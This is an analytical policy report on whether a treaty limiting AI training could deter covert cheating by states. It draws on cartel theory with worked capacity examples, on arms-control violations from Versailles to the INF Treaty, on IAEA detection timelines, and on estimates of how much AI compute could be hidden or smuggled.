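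Wiseman's theorem applies to extremely patient firms. For ordinary firms, more patience makes a quick gain from undercutting less attractive but a permanent monopoly more attractive, and either effect can be larger. In Wiseman's main model, everyone can also see how strong each firm is, and price wars are public, so the model is a better description of the temptation to win permanently than of a program that stays hidden.

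### Reasons to comply anyway

Much of the argument depends on the lead being worth a lot. If v is close to zero, the model reduces to the cartel model, and even a permanent lead hardly matters. If the lead added only 0.1 a year for each year of cheating, a very patient government would tolerate a lag of up to 50 years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Capabilities may improve so gradually that no single step gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. Military strength may still depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. And if well-funded spies can steal a model, competitors may always be able to catch up. In the model, dependence on large numbers of weapons lowers v, and theft raises δ. But a government will decide whether to cheat based on what it believes a lead would bring,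 and it may believe that a lead would be decisive.

Danger from the technology itself could also discourage cheating. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would hit both states. If the states consider the catastrophe bad enough relative to the prize for winning, pausing is better for each of them, even without an enforcer. A smaller advantage for the winner makes this condition easier to meet.

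This kind of deterrent works without inspectors, because a covert program can go wrong whether or not anyone has found it. Its strength depends on how bad the cheater thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose a covert program carries a 15 percent risk of wiping out everything the cheater would have earned from the start. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the permitted lag with a permanent lead rises from 1.64 years to about 2.4. If the cheater considers a catastrophe twice as large a loss as the whole value of the agreement, the permitted lag is about 4.2 years. But a government confident in its engineers would put the risk much lower than 15 percent.

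The leading state may be more willing to accept a limit on AI than the state behind it. In one scenario Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. Inspectors may therefore have more reason to worry about the follower. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms can't sustain an equal split of the profit, but they can sustain an agreement that gives 90 percent to whichever is stronger. An AI limit that let the leader keep its lead might hold for the same reason.

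Such generosity becomes dangerous if the lead came from cheating. A cheater that has got ahead may sincerely want to stop, and the other side may be tempted to agree, since racing from behind is expensive and risky. But if both return to the limit with the cheater still in front, the cheater earns 10 a year plus the value of its lead. Any government that expected such terms would gain by cheating, however quickly the other side found out.

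## What happens to collusion when a cheater can build lasting capacity?

A firm can cheat on a cartel by secretly building a bigger factory, and it still has the factory when the other firms find out. Of the cases economists have modelled, this is the closest to a government secretly training AI in breach of an agreed limit. Lasting capacity makes collusion much harder to sustain if the only punishment is a return to ordinary competition. The effect is smaller if the factory wears out, or if honest firms keep enough capacity to retaliate.

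### How a bigger plant weakens the threat

*Is capital a collusion device?* (Feuerstein and Gersbach, 2003) studies two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. The firms restrict output, and each threatens to compete forever if the other expands. The paper compares reversible capital with irreversible capital, which a firm has to keep paying for once it is installed.

Irreversibility has two opposing effects. It makes cheating less attractive, because the cheater must pay for its new plant forever. But it also makes the punishment milder, because the cheater can build a lot of capacity before the punishment starts. Feuerstein and Gersbach found that the second effect is larger and that, with irreversible capital, collusion breaks down at realistic interest rates. *Collusion in an investment game*, a master's thesis by Fagart (2011), describes their result as good for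 collusion, which contradicts their own summary.

An invented example shows both effects. Two firms sell a chemical, and the price of a tonne in dollars is 120 minus the total number of tonnes they sell in a year. Each tonne of yearly capacity costs $24 a year, and running it costs nothing extra. If each firm limits its output to 24 tonnes a year, the price is $72 and each makes a profit of $1,152. If they compete, each produces 32 tonnes and makes $1,024.

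Suppose first that the firms lease their equipment and can return it at any time. A cheater earns the most, $1,296, by producing 36 tonnes in the year before its rival can respond. After that, both firms compete at 32 tonnes. Compared with colluding, the cheater gains $144 once and loses $128 in every later year, so cheating pays only at a discount rate above 89 percent.

Now suppose the cheater has to build the plant and pay for it forever. If its rival still expanded to 32 tonnes, the cheater would earn $1,008 a year, which is $16 less than with leased equipment because it must keep paying for surplus plant. But the rival now faces a fuller market, so its most profitable output is only 30 tonnes. That lower output adds $72 a year to the cheater's earnings, bringing them to $1,080.

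A cheater that understands this will build more than 36 tonnes.

| Cheater's capacity | Profit in the first year | Rival's later output | Yearly profit after that | Cheating pays at discount rates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tonnes, leased | $1,296 | 32 tonnes | $1,024 | 89% |
| 36 tonnes, permanent | $1,296 | 30 tonnes | $1,080 | 50% |
| 40 tonnes, permanent | $1,280 | 28 tonnes | $1,120 | 25% |
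| 44 tonnes, permanent | $1,232 | 26 tonnes | $1,144 | 10% |
| 46 tonnes, permanent | $1,196 | 25 tonnes | $1,150 | 4.5% |

At any discount rate above zero, the cheater can find a size at which a permanent plant is profitable. As the plant gets larger, the first-year gain shrinks, but the later losses shrink faster.

### What can restore the threat

The 24-tonne agreement fails partly because it leaves the honest firm so small. If the firms agree on 26 tonnes each, each earns $1,144, only $8 less. But the honest firm now has 26 tonnes of plant that it has already paid for and will keep running whatever the cheater builds. Cheating is then unprofitable at any plant size unless the discount rate is above 22 percent. Stigler expected cartels that are bad at detecting cheating to set modest prices. Here, a looser limit has the further advantage of leaving the honest firm stronger.

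Collusion is also easier to sustain when plant wears out. Suppose the cheater's plant lasts for 30 years after discovery, after which both firms compete at 32 tonnes each. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cheating of any size on the 24-tonne agreement no longer pays. This assumes that the cheater can't renew its plant before the rival expands. If it can, it may keep its advantage indefinitely. Growing demand also helps, because it creates a continuing need for new plant, and the honest firm can punish the cheater by building it first.

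When two European paper companies wanted to merge, the European Commission at first objected that the remaining firms might coordinate on capacity. It later concluded that such coordination would be too difficult and cleared the merger along with a related one (*Case No COMP/M.2499*, 2001). *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) suggests that the Commission may have overestimated the difficulty.

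The honest firm could also punish more harshly. In the example, if the cheater has built 44 tonnes, the honest firm could expand to 32 tonnes instead of 26. The cheater's profit would drop from $1,144 to $880. But the honest firm's own profit would also fall by $36 a year, so the cheater may not believe the threat.

The threat becomes believable if the rival already owns 32 tonnes of capacity and has left 8 of them idle. It has already paid for the idle plant, so running it is profitable once the cheater expands. Economists have found that colluding firms may need such a reserve. *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1990) describes a model by Benoit and Krishna in which every firm holds spare capacity in every collusive outcome. Firms in this kind of model choose their capacity once, at the start, so none can secretly build more later.

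Spare plant can cost more than it is worth. In the chemical example, 8 tonnes of idle capacity cost each firm $192 a year, which cuts its profit under the agreement to $960, less than it would earn by competing. Knittel and Lepore found that firms should hold plenty of capacity as a threat if it is cheap, but little if it is expensive, so that a cheater can't expand its sales by much.

Laboratory evidence is a reason to be cautious about large reserves. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Normann and Fonseca ran repeated markets with two or three firms and varied how much each could produce. Prices were lower when the firms had more capacity. Spare capacity lets each firm threaten cheaters with harsher punishment, but it also gives each firm a bigger opportunity to cheat.

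The same choice arises with AI chips. Two governments could keep idle data centres ready so they can respond quickly to cheating, or keep the total number of chips low so a cheater has few to use. The second approach protects them only against chips they know about.

### When patience makes things worse

A long-lived plant can look like a better investment to a more patient firm, because patience acts like a lower interest rate. If a tonne of capacity costs $240 to build, financing it costs $24 a year at 10 percent interest but only $12 at 5 percent. In one case of Fagart's two-firm model, a firm that expands faces no real punishment, so patience only makes the plant cheaper and collusion harder.

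Fagart also found that patience can help when firms may use any believable punishment. The thesis applied the theorem by Hörner and colleagues to show that extremely patient firms could sustain any division of the monopoly profit, whatever capacity they started with. The earlier result differs because the only punishment it allows is a return to ordinary competition. A patient victim may accept the losses from a harsher price war if it would bring the firms back to their agreement.

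Patient firms may also prefer to dominate the market rather than collude. *Cartel Formation With Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* (Paha, 2013) uses a computer model of two firms that invest in capacity, lose some of it over time and choose whether to collude. When the firms were patient and capacity wore out quickly, they raced for dominance and one ended up much larger. The larger firm then had little reason to collude, and the threat of a price war wasn't always enough to keep it in an agreement. When the firms were impatient and capacity lasted, they stayed closer in size and a cartel was easier to form.

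Fast depreciation therefore doesn't always help. It erodes the lead of a firm that has cheated once, but it may also encourage a race if the losing firm can let its plant run down and give up. *The Value of Collusion with Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* (Paha, 2017) uses a later version of the model and finds that firms able to invest in capacity may sometimes value collusion less than competition.

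Real cartels show that too much capacity can also push firms towards an agreement. Paha reported on 41 cartel cases that the European Commission prosecuted between 2001 and 2010. In 28 of them, competition had intensified before the firms colluded, and in 13 the Commission mentioned excess capacity. In the citric acid industry, for example, one firm expanded heavily in 1985 and 1988, which contributed to prices falling by about 45 percent by 1990. The firms formed a cartel in 1991. These cases show that rivals sometimes agree to stop an expensive race after it has started, though they don't test Paha's claim about patience.

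Timing matters similarly in *The Dynamics of Industry Investments*, a model of two firms entering a growing market. At first, each firm tries to build before the other, and one of them builds the first plant too early. Once both have capacity, they may be able to collude by postponing further investment. If AI is similar, two governments that already have advanced models may find it easier to agree on a pause than two governments competing to build the first one.

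### Which part of the race to limit

Fershtman and Muller (1986) showed in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* that an agreement on prices can last forever even if the firms go on competing in investment. The firms they studied bargain over prices and market shares while each builds up its own capital, such as machinery, technical skill or a good reputation. More capital gives a firm more bargaining power.

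To see why, suppose a firm plans to leave the agreement on a certain date. It has the same capital just before that date as just after, because sudden large investments are prohibitively expensive. With that capital, it earns more inside the agreement than outside, so it would do better to stay a little longer. This is true of any date it might choose.

The argument depends on the other firms noticing the cheating and responding at once, so that the cheater gains nothing while they catch up. Fershtman and Muller also expected firms to be more reluctant to limit capital than prices. A firm can change its prices quickly if an agreement breaks down, but it may need years to build the plant it had agreed not to build. An AI limit is like an agreement to limit capital. An agreement on how armies may use AI is closer to a price agreement, since both countries can keep training whatever models they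 like.

Leaving investment unrestricted has a drawback, however. *Anticipated Collusion and Excess Capacity*, by Brander and Harris, models firms that jointly decide how much to sell and divide the sales according to how much capacity each has, which gives each firm a reason to build more. If they end up with capacity they don't use, they are worse off than if they had never cooperated. Governments that divided the benefits of AI according to who had the most capable models would have the same incentive to race.

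Some cartels do limit capacity directly. Steel producers have closed blast furnaces together, and airlines have quietly agreed not to add seats. Fagart and Boshoff modelled such cartels in 2026 and found that the effects can outlast the cartels themselves, according to a summary by their research centre at Stellenbosch University, CCLE (2026). Capacity decisions made during a cartel can change how the industry develops, possibly permanently, and prices may stay high even after the firms stop colluding. Investigators who treat the years before or after a cartel as normal competition can misjudge the overcharge by as much as 40 percent.

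Under an AI limit, a slow recovery would make the honest side take longer to respond, while the cheater would have kept its own chips and researchers at work.

### How closely AI resembles a factory

Secret AI research is harder to detect than secret production. In the chemical example, a cheater can't profit from its plant without selling what it makes. With 44 tonnes of plant capacity, it pushes the price down from $72 to $52 in the first year, so its rival can detect the cheating with little need for spying. But a government can keep a covert model off the market and still use it to get ahead in research or weapons.

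Rivals can restrain each other better if they can respond to what each has already built. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) found that firms able to do this can credibly deter each other from investing too early. Firms using simpler strategies that don't respond to rivals' capital fall into a "preemption trap," in which competition wipes out the value of investing. Governments that can't see each other's models are closer to this trap because they can't respond to what their rivals have built.

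Depreciation could make AI restraint easier or harder. Chips wear out and become outdated, as factories do. A trained model doesn't wear out, and it becomes outdated only when someone builds a better one. The honest side won't build one while it keeps to the limit, so the cheater keeps its lead. Once the cheating is discovered, the honest side can start racing again, and the cheater's old models may then lose their value quickly.

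Knowledge spreads more easily than factories do, which makes restraint easier. A chemical company whose rival has built a new plant still has to pay for its own, whereas a government may be able to copy or steal what a rival's covert program has produced. Leaks would make a covert program less rewarding and might also reveal it. But a cheater has strong reason to keep its best methods secret, which slows their spread.

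A factory also becomes less useful as it grows. In the example, a cheater that built 52 tonnes would earn only $1,040 in its first year, less than it earned by being honest, because the extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. AI research may work the opposite way if a better model helps build the next one. The cheater could then renew its lead faster than it wears out, which would make restraint much harder.

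The honest firm in the example also stays in business. It has 26 tonnes of plant left and earns $676 a year, so it can still punish the cheater and perhaps negotiate a new agreement. Wiseman's price wars show how much worse the problem becomes when one side can eliminate the other, and a decisive AI lead might have the same effect.

Even the chance of a legitimate breakthrough can weaken an agreement. Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit, and undercutting the other would double a firm's profit for a year but leave both with nothing afterwards. The agreement holds at annual discount rates up to 100 percent. If each year also brings a 30 percent chance that one of the firms, each equally likely, invents something that drives the other out, the agreement holds only at rates up to 40 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, even perfectly patient firms would have no reason to keep the agreement.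 An AI limit that caps training but leaves research free could face this problem without anyone cheating.

The law makes some parts of an agreement easier for governments than for cartels. Firms that fix prices have to meet in secret, can't enforce their promises in court and risk a member confessing to the authorities. Governments can sign a treaty openly, admit inspectors and agree in advance on compensation. But a firm that loses a price war still has police and courts to protect its property from the winner. A government that has kept to an AI limit and fallen behind has no such protection, so it has more reason to suspect its rival and start a covert program of its own.

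## How have arms agreements coped with slow detection?

In the models so far, a side that discovers cheating carries out its threat. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that governments would do this reliably. In January 1961, when Washington was debating how to catch secret Soviet nuclear tests, he published an article called "After Detection—What?" He argued that good inspectors won't deter a government that thinks it can discourage, dodge or absorb the other side's reaction.

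Iklé had already studied the problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the reactions he considered. He expected sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought governments would struggle to keep sanctions in place. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget. The remaining option was a military response. The injured side could rebuild the forces it would have had without the treaty, which Iklé called a restorative measure. But a cheater that expects nothing worse can think "heads you lose, tails we're even", so Iklé wanted injured states to go further and arm beyond the old level, even though this would cost money and might speed up the arms race.

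Resuming the race after a government breaks an AI limit is a restorative measure. It hurts a cheater that valued the limit, but not one that signed only to slow its rival down. A cheater that keeps its lead gains overall.

### How soon is soon enough?

American officials settled on a test for verification that partly answers Iklé. Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI study, *Verification*, cites an early version from the Senate hearings on SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty "adequately" verifiable if US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

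The Reagan administration thought this too lax and demanded "effective" verification, but it defined "effective" in much the same way when defending its own treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, as Brookings' *The INF Treaty* explains. At the Senate hearings, the negotiator Paul Nitze said the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes this definition and Secretary of State James Baker's 1992 addition that inspectors should also notice patterns of small violations, even if they posed no immediate danger.

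Nitze's test requires a government to respond before the cheater has gained anything important. It is stricter than the 1979 version because the response must deny the cheater the benefit of the violation. A government could respond promptly to a covert AI program and still fail the test if the cheater kept what it had learned.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown argued in 1979 that Soviet cheating small enough to hide wouldn't be worth the political risk, and that cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. As SIPRI points out, this argument relied on both sides already having so many weapons that only a huge effort could shift the balance.

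Hidden missiles also become less useful with age. Nitze conceded that no inspection system could rule out a few in the Soviet Union. But according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony, the Soviet army would trust them less and less because it couldn't test-fire them in secret. A covert AI program doesn't have this problem, because its engineers can test a model indoors as often as they like.

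### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines timely detection in numbers. Its inspectors check that governments don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to make bombs. They start from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. This amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

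The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It calls this the conversion time, which is a much narrower idea than the time a covert AI program needs to reach a decisive lead. The agency assumes a worst case in which the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the process and made the bomb's other components. A 2001 IAEA glossary also gives the target time for detecting a diversion.

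| Material | Conversion time | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These targets can leave little or no time to respond. If a state removes plutonium oxide from a store the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish the metal parts within three weeks, about a week before the inspector returns. Even where the target matches the conversion time, the only time left to respond is the time the state needs to move the material and assemble the bomb, which the IAEA doesn't include in that figure.

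Inspectors also have to catch slow theft. A state that took about 150 grams of plutonium a week would have a significant quantity within a year, so the agency compares each plant's records with what its inspectors measure there. Because measurements are never exact, the agency has to accept some mistakes. According to the 2001 glossary, it works with a 90 percent chance of detection where it wants a high level of assurance and 20 percent where a low level will do. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less.

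Nuclear inspectors can work from a "significant quantity" because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. An AI treaty has no equivalent, so MIRI had to guess at its ceiling on training compute. A thousand H100 chips could reach that ceiling in about a month, so inspectors would have to look more than once a month to be sure of catching such a run before it finished. A hundred chips would take nearly ten months.

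### A year's warning in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to slow any cheating so that other governments would have more time to respond. Negotiators focused on breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to abandon its limits. US officials put Iran's at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year. Under the deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. If inspectors needed a month to notice a breakout that took a year, other governments would have eleven months to respond instead of one or two.

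The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but that estimate covered only plants that inspectors knew about. Many members of Congress opposed the deal partly because they thought it left Iran plenty of chances to cheat (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018).

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the deal's limits, and by 2024 US officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. By then Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. A new agreement, or air strikes like those of 2025, could remove the centrifuges, but the engineers would still know how to run them.

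### Four violations compared

Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia have all secretly broken arms agreements. The table compares four cases. Some dates are approximate because the violators hid when they began.

| Violation | Start | First suspicion | Accepted finding | Response | What the violator kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles | 1920 | Early 1920s | Piecemeal in the 1920s; Germany announced the rest in 1935 | Threats of occupation at first, later only protests | Trained officers and pilots, weapon designs, skilled workers |
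| Soviet biological weapons program | Already under way when the ban took effect in 1975 | 1979 at the latest | 1989, from a defector; Russia admitted it in 1992 | Private protests, then joint inspections that stalled | Knowledge, and military laboratories closed to foreigners |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | 1983 | By 1985 in Washington; Moscow admitted it in 1989 | Six years of pressure to demolish it | Nothing of military use |
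| Russian 9M729 missile | Flight tests from the late 2000s | After 2010 | 2014 in Washington; 2018 across NATO | Talks, sanctions, US withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019 | The missile, by then in service |

The German and Krasnoyarsk cases are the most useful for thinking about AI because the gains from cheating lasted in the German case but not at Krasnoyarsk.

### How Germany accumulated small gains

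The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. According to Koch and colleagues, the German army began evading the limits at once. It kept its forbidden General Staff under the name "Troops Office". The arms maker Krupp designed a family of tanks, called them tractors and secretly built prototypes. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. Foreign shipyards built submarines to German designs, and by 1934 the parts for twelve more were in Kiel awaiting assembly.

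Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together the violations laid the foundations for Hitler's rearmament. Brown's double bind would have failed here, because each step was small enough to hide or excuse, while the total was large enough to matter. Some steps may even have been legal, since the treaty didn't explicitly stop German firms from making weapons abroad.

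Obeying the treaty helped Germany too. It had to scrap its old heavy weapons, so it could later build modern ones while France and Britain still held large stocks of ageing equipment. The Allies had insisted on long terms of service so that Germany couldn't pass large numbers of young men through the army, but this created a small, highly professional force that could train and lead a much bigger one. An AI limit that kept research teams together might similarly leave each side ready to expand quickly.

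Rearmament shifted the balance of power, though Germany built most of the weapons after Hitler took office in 1933. The secret work mainly shortened the time Germany needed to rearm once it stopped hiding the effort. A covert AI program could likewise be dangerous without reaching a decisive lead on its own, because it would give its owner a head start in any open race that followed.

The Allies were slow partly because they couldn't see everything. They had let Germany set up a committee to coordinate inspections, and its officers blocked or delayed visits. Germany shut inspectors out almost completely for most of 1923, after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr industrial region.

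The Allies knew enough about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles to act, but mostly didn't. Pressure had worked when they tried it. In 1922, a threat to occupy the Ruhr reportedly persuaded Germany to cut its regular army to the legal size. By the mid-1920s, many people in Britain thought the treaty too harsh, and even France was tiring of enforcing it. The inspectors left in early 1927 with several questions still open, and the League of Nations, which took over from them, did nothing. In 1935 Hitler openly rejected the limits and the Allies still only protested, so better spying would probably not have changed much.

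### A radar that the Soviet Union could demolish

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against nuclear missiles. It required early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a radar further inland could help direct a national defence. In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing away from it.

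When American officials signed the treaty, they thought the Soviet government was very unlikely to build an illegal radar, since the United States was almost certain to detect one. The Soviet government built one anyway. Koch and colleagues think it assumed it could tolerate the American reaction, which is the problem Iklé had described.

The Soviet government was wrong about that. The Reagan and Bush administrations insisted for six years that the radar had to come down, while Moscow tried one explanation or proposal after another. Mikhail Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, and his foreign minister publicly admitted the violation a month later. Koch and colleagues suspect that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without the change of leadership that brought Gorbachev to power.

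About ten years after construction began, the Soviet Union had gained almost nothing, because an unfinished radar can't track missiles. Finishing it would have given the Soviets a head start on a part of a national missile defence that is slow to build, but they would still have needed far more interceptors than the treaty allowed. Hafemeister considers the violation clear-cut but not militarily significant, whereas the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* counted missile-tracking radars among the most serious Soviet violations. Either way, demolishing the radar ended the danger, and the balance of power had not changed.

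If inspectors find a secret data centre while it is unfinished, they can have it taken apart before it does any harm, as with the radar. Once it has trained a model, it is more like the German flying school, because the government can keep a copy of the model somewhere else while inspectors watch the demolition.

### Suspicion without proof

The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet other governments didn't learn its true scale for well over a decade. The treaty banning such weapons did not provide for inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

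The United States also had trouble getting others to trust its evidence. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but couldn't build support for the charge. According to Roberts, many friendly governments concluded that Washington couldn't keep its evidence straight. Roberts adds that they may have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to punish anyone.

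A senior Soviet scientist described the program to British intelligence in 1989. The British and American governments still protested only in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken Gorbachev. So the delay arose first because they didn't see the program, then because they couldn't prove it existed, and finally because they didn't act. The scientists kept gaining knowledge throughout, but this didn't upset a balance of power that rested on nuclear weapons.

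The INF Treaty provided for inspectors, but they left in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of the banned missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that their departure left the treaty vulnerable, and says the United States learned of Russia's violation after 2010. Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 and withdrew in 2019.

In the meantime, US officials considered building new missiles and suspending other arms agreements. Several analysts warned that abandoning those agreements could harm the United States by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Iklé had predicted this kind of reluctance. Russia kept building missiles, but they changed the overall balance less than they might have because it already had similar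 ones on ships and aircraft.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody can study a violation that nobody has found. Amrom Katz, a critic of American verification in the 1970s, liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". SIPRI dismisses this as a tautology that serves to keep people afraid. It is a poor argument against treaties, but it does describe a real gap in the evidence. Suppose ten governments cheat, and four are caught after five years each while the other six are still undetected after twenty. The average detection lag among the known cases is five years, but the true average is at least fourteen.

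The sample is also skewed in the other direction because Koch and colleagues, as they acknowledge, chose only cases of cheating. It leaves out governments that complied because they expected to get caught. Governments can also mistakenly conclude that another country is cheating. The United States and its partners invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq had mostly destroyed soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

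None of the technologies in these cases improved itself. A state that has secretly made one bomb's worth of plutonium, for example, can't use it to make the next batch faster. If AI systems speed up AI research, a covert program might make most of its progress in its last few months. Inspectors who judged the danger by the program's early pace would then overestimate how much time they had.

### What carries over to AI

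SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. An AI limit could use the same standard, but nobody yet knows how much time there would be to detect a violation and respond.

Past responses have been very slow. Krasnoyarsk is the only one of the four cases in which pressure made the violator give up what it had built, and the concession came six years after discovery. If a covert AI program could reach a decisive lead in two years, a response that slow would fail even if the other side detected the program on its first day.

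Koch and colleagues recommend that governments work out the likely violations and their own responses before they sign. They admit this is politically awkward, since a government may not want people to know that it is preparing for its new partner to cheat. But planning ahead would shorten the part of the delay that better inspectors can't reduce.

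## How large could a covert AI program be, and how long could it stay hidden?

Estimates of the computing power a state could hide from an AI treaty range from about 10,000 to almost 3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100e would reach MIRI's upper training ceiling in about three days. All the estimates rest on judgement, because no government has yet had to enforce a treaty like this. It is even harder to estimate how long a program would stay hidden, because that depends on analysts and politicians as well as satellites.

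### How many chips could a state hide?

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect events to follow it.

A supplement to Plan A estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan's policies competently. Plan A assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median estimate of about 1.5 million.

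Those figures describe what China could acquire without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still have strong suspicions. The estimate leaves out any detection after the deal starts. In the scenario's covert-program branch, the program has only about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. A secret project would have roughly one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Members of the team had different intuitions about all this and think further work could improve the numbers a lot.

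The estimate depends heavily on finding nearly every existing chip. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the planners expect to track down 98.5 percent of them, because large data centres are hard to hide and sales records lead to most of the rest. That would leave 1.5 percent of 200 million chips, or 3 million, unfound.

An author at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement, but adds that nobody knows. Figures from the research group Epoch AI suggest that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so MIRI's range is 0.05 to 2.3 percent of the total. That covers the whole of Plan A's percentage range, although MIRI's guess looks much more optimistic when stated as a number of chips. A given percentage leaves more chips hidden if the world has more of them when a treaty starts.

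Chip production records can be used to estimate how large a covert program could be. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could also trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that number as an approximate limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. Most of those million chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips.

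| Estimate | Hidden compute | Share of world stock | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 80 percent range | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e | 0.1–1.4% | A competent Chinese diversion before a 2029 deal |
| Plan A, scenario | About 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | The covert program in one branch of the story |
| MIRI author's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e | 0.05–2.3% of the 2025 stock | Chips that escape monitoring |
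| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | 5% | Rough upper limit from production records |

### What chip smuggling shows

The best evidence on undetected diversion comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's stock and 3 percent of the world's. That global share is more than twice the top of Plan A's percentage range.

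Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for weak allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on investigative reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

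Two cases account for most of the about 282,000 H100e in the known allegations. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro and covers 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and covers 111,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the known total would fall by about 40 percent.

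Nobody has measured how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute has been detected, with a median of 25 percent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 282,000 figure is accurate, the true total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, were fairly close to Epoch AI's, but they don't independently confirm it because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the Center's work.

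The total has probably grown since. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026. A commentary published in December, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of such chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The cases in Epoch AI's list total less than half that.

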